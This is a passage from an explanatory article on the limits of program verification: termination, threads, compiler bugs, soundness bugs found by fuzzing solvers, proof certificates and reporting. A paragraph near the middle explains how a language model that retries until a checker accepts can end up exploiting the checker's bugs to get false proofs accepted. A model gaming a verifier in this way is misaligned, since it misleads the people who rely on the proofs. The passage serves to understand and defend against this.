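The invariant "x + y = n and x ≥ 0" still holds at the start, and the loop preserves it because it changes neither x nor y. If the loop ended, x would be 0, so the invariant would give y = n, which is the postcondition. The proof passes, but for any positive n the program never finishes.

A termination check for the original loop can use x as the falling quantity. With I as the invariant, the extra condition is:

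```
I ∧ x > 0 ∧ step ⇒ 0 ≤ x' < x
```

The original body sets x' to x − 1, so the condition holds. With the empty body, x' = x and the check fails. A language model can also propose the decreasing quantity, and a solver can check it like any other guess. Dafny requires a termination argument by default, but VeriBMC's three conditions do not include one.

Termination can also depend on whether integers are bounded. A loop that adds 1 to i while i ≤ n always ends if they are unbounded. But if both variables are unsigned 32-bit integers and n is 4,294,967,295, i can never exceed n, so the loop runs forever.

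Such faults can be security problems. *Testing Program Analyzers and Verifiers*, a report by Christakis, Donaldson and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes work by Caterina Urban and Naïm Moussaoui Remil on programs that an outsider's input can force to run forever, whatever the other inputs are.

### Threads and compilers

The usual invariant conditions assume that only the loop body changes the variables. If another thread set x to 700, the add-7 assertion would fail even though it had been proved.

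ESBMC can check programs with several threads, but it limits the number of context switches, the points at which execution passes from one thread to another. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and two threads each read it, add 1 and write the result back. If the first thread reads 0, and the second then runs completely before the first writes its result, the counter ends at 1 instead of 2. This takes two switches. With a limit of one, the threads can only run one after the other, so ESBMC would find no fault.

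Source-code verification also normally assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly. Donaldson (2026) points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that if a verifying compiler silently produces wrong code, the source-level guarantees are lost, and neither code review nor verification will reveal the error.

For *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)* (2022), Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues looked for bugs in Dafny by running randomly generated programs through it on 100 machines for three months. Dafny's developers confirmed 31 bugs, 19 of them in the compilers that translate Dafny into C#, Java, Go and JavaScript. One test program should have printed "false false", but only the Java version did. The C#, Go and JavaScript versions each printed a different wrong answer.

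Comparing the compilers' outputs could not expose every bug. All four compilers translated the superset operator as the subset operator, so their outputs matched. The error was found only because the Dafny verifier's result contradicted the running program's behavior.

One solution is to verify the compiler, but this takes a lot of work. According to Donaldson, the verified C compiler CompCert has about 42,000 lines, of which 32,000 are the correctness proof and about 6,000 are the compiler. Testing the compiled program takes less work. *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny* presents DTest, which uses Dafny's verifier to generate unit tests. On two libraries compiled to C#, these tests executed 79% and 62% of the statements.

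A reader commenting on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* suggests writing software directly in a prover's language, such as Lean, to avoid a gap between the program and its model. This removes one translation, but the program still needs a compiler and a runtime (the supporting code it uses while running). *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes how fuzzing a verified Lean version of the compression library zlib revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover.

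### Bugs in the verification tools

A checker is usually called sound because of its design, but its code may still contain a soundness bug that makes it accept a false claim. Researchers look for these bugs by fuzzing the tools with problems whose answers they know or can compare. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) reports a year of tests on Z3 and CVC4 with the fuzzer OpFuzz. *Once4All* (2025) reports tests of Z3 and cvc5, CVC4's successor. The seminar report by Christakis and colleagues covers tests of program analysers and of commercial tools that compare hardware designs with software specifications.

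| Tools tested | Fuzzer | Bugs or issues | Soundness bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 and CVC4 | OpFuzz | 819 confirmed | 184 |
| Z3 and cvc5 | Once4All | 43 confirmed | 4 |
| Eight analysers for C and C++ | Sherlock | 24 | 16 |
| Hardware equivalence checkers | Equifuzz | 12 confirmed | 7 |

The projects used different methods and ran for different lengths of time, so the table does not show which tools are safest. Most of the Once4All bugs were crashes, which stop a proof instead of making a false one pass. Three of the bugs it found in Z3 had been there for more than six years. Heavily tested solvers still have undiscovered bugs. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020) reported 29 critical bugs in three mature solvers, and *Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026) reported 39 new bugs in Z3 and cvc5 after a six-month campaign.

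One of the 39 was a soundness bug in Z3. The formula required two integers whose product was 6.95232, which is impossible, but Z3 returned "sat" with values for them. In program verification, a wrong "sat" usually leads to a false alarm, and anyone can detect the error by substituting the values into the formula. A wrong "unsat" is more dangerous because the verifier treats it as a proof, and it comes with no values to check.

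Verifiers can have bugs of their own, besides those in their solvers. Donaldson mentions an early fuzzing project that led to 50 fixes in Frama-C. Irfan and colleagues found a soundness bug in Dafny's rules for maps. Dafny allows a set to contain only values that it can compare for equality, which excludes functions, but the verifier accepted a set of functions extracted from a map. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) found no soundness failures in Boogie, the verifier that Dafny uses, although its random programs were unlikely to trigger the solver's rarer bugs.

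Researchers disagree about how much these bugs matter. At the seminar, Donaldson argued against routinely fuzzing verifiers because a verifier bug can cause a disaster only if the user's program also has a bug, the verifier bug hides it, tests and reviews miss it, and the result is serious. Others replied that one fault in a verifier can affect many programs, and that verifiers become more important as developers rely on proofs instead of tests.

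Language models weaken Donaldson's argument, because a system that keeps trying until a checker accepts something is also, in effect, searching for the checker's bugs. Suppose a bug makes the checker accept one in 10,000 attempts to prove a false claim. A person who makes ten attempts would probably never encounter the bug, but a model that makes 10,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one false proof accepted.

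Models can also help find weaknesses directly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug the company found while using GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean versions up to 4.33.1 displayed a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The bug involved a function that extracts parts of strings, and Lean's kernel was sound. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, but it shows that users who trust what appears on the screen depend on more than the kernel.

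### Checking the checker

A solver can support an "unsat" with a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning that a smaller program can check. In the loop that moves x into y, for example, sufficiency requires that x + y = n, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 together imply y = n. If y were not n, there would be two cases:

```
y > n:   add x ≥ 0 to get x + y > n, which contradicts x + y = n
y < n:   add x ≤ 0 to get x + y < n, which contradicts x + y = n
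```

The solver may have searched through many combinations to find these two additions, but the checker only has to repeat them, so a bug in the search does no harm unless the checker also accepts a wrong step. Certificates are especially useful for experimental solvers such as the one in *LLM2SMT* (2026), which contains no human-written code.

A certificate shows that the solver's answer is correct for the formula it was given, but the verifier may have translated the program into the wrong formula. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (2024) addresses part of this problem by formally validating the translation of the program into a simplified intermediate language. A verifier such as Boogie then produces its formulas from that intermediate version.

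If no certificate is available, a user can run a second solver. ESBMC makes this easy because it supports several, including Z3, Bitwuzla and cvc5. Agreement between separately developed solvers is reassuring, but they may still share a mistake, as Dafny's four compilers did. Both solvers also receive the same formula, so an error in translating the program into that formula affects both. A second verifier with its own translation is a stronger check, provided it uses the same integer widths and assumptions.

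### What to report with a verified result

A reader needs to know which claim the tool proved and under what conditions. For the add-7 loop, a useful report might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | x ≠ 700 after every addition; termination not checked |
| Semantics | Unbounded integers, one thread |
| Bounds | None; the invariant x mod 7 = 3 covers every iteration |
| Assumptions | x starts at 3; no external code |
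| Tools | Names, versions and settings of the verifier and solver; no certificate checked |

The report should state the specific property proved, because "verified" could mean anything from "no array access out of bounds" to full agreement with a specification. It should include any stubs the program uses and identify who or what wrote them. It should also identify the exact version of the source code and, if the claim extends to the running program, the compiler.

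Pirzada and colleagues give several of these details for VeriBMC: ESBMC version 8.2, k-induction as the proof rule and a limit of 600 seconds per program. Readers can use version numbers to find which results to check again when someone discovers a bug, such as the one in Lean 4.33.1. The semantics can matter even more. If the entry for the add-7 loop listed "unsigned 32-bit integers", the correct verdict would be "refuted".
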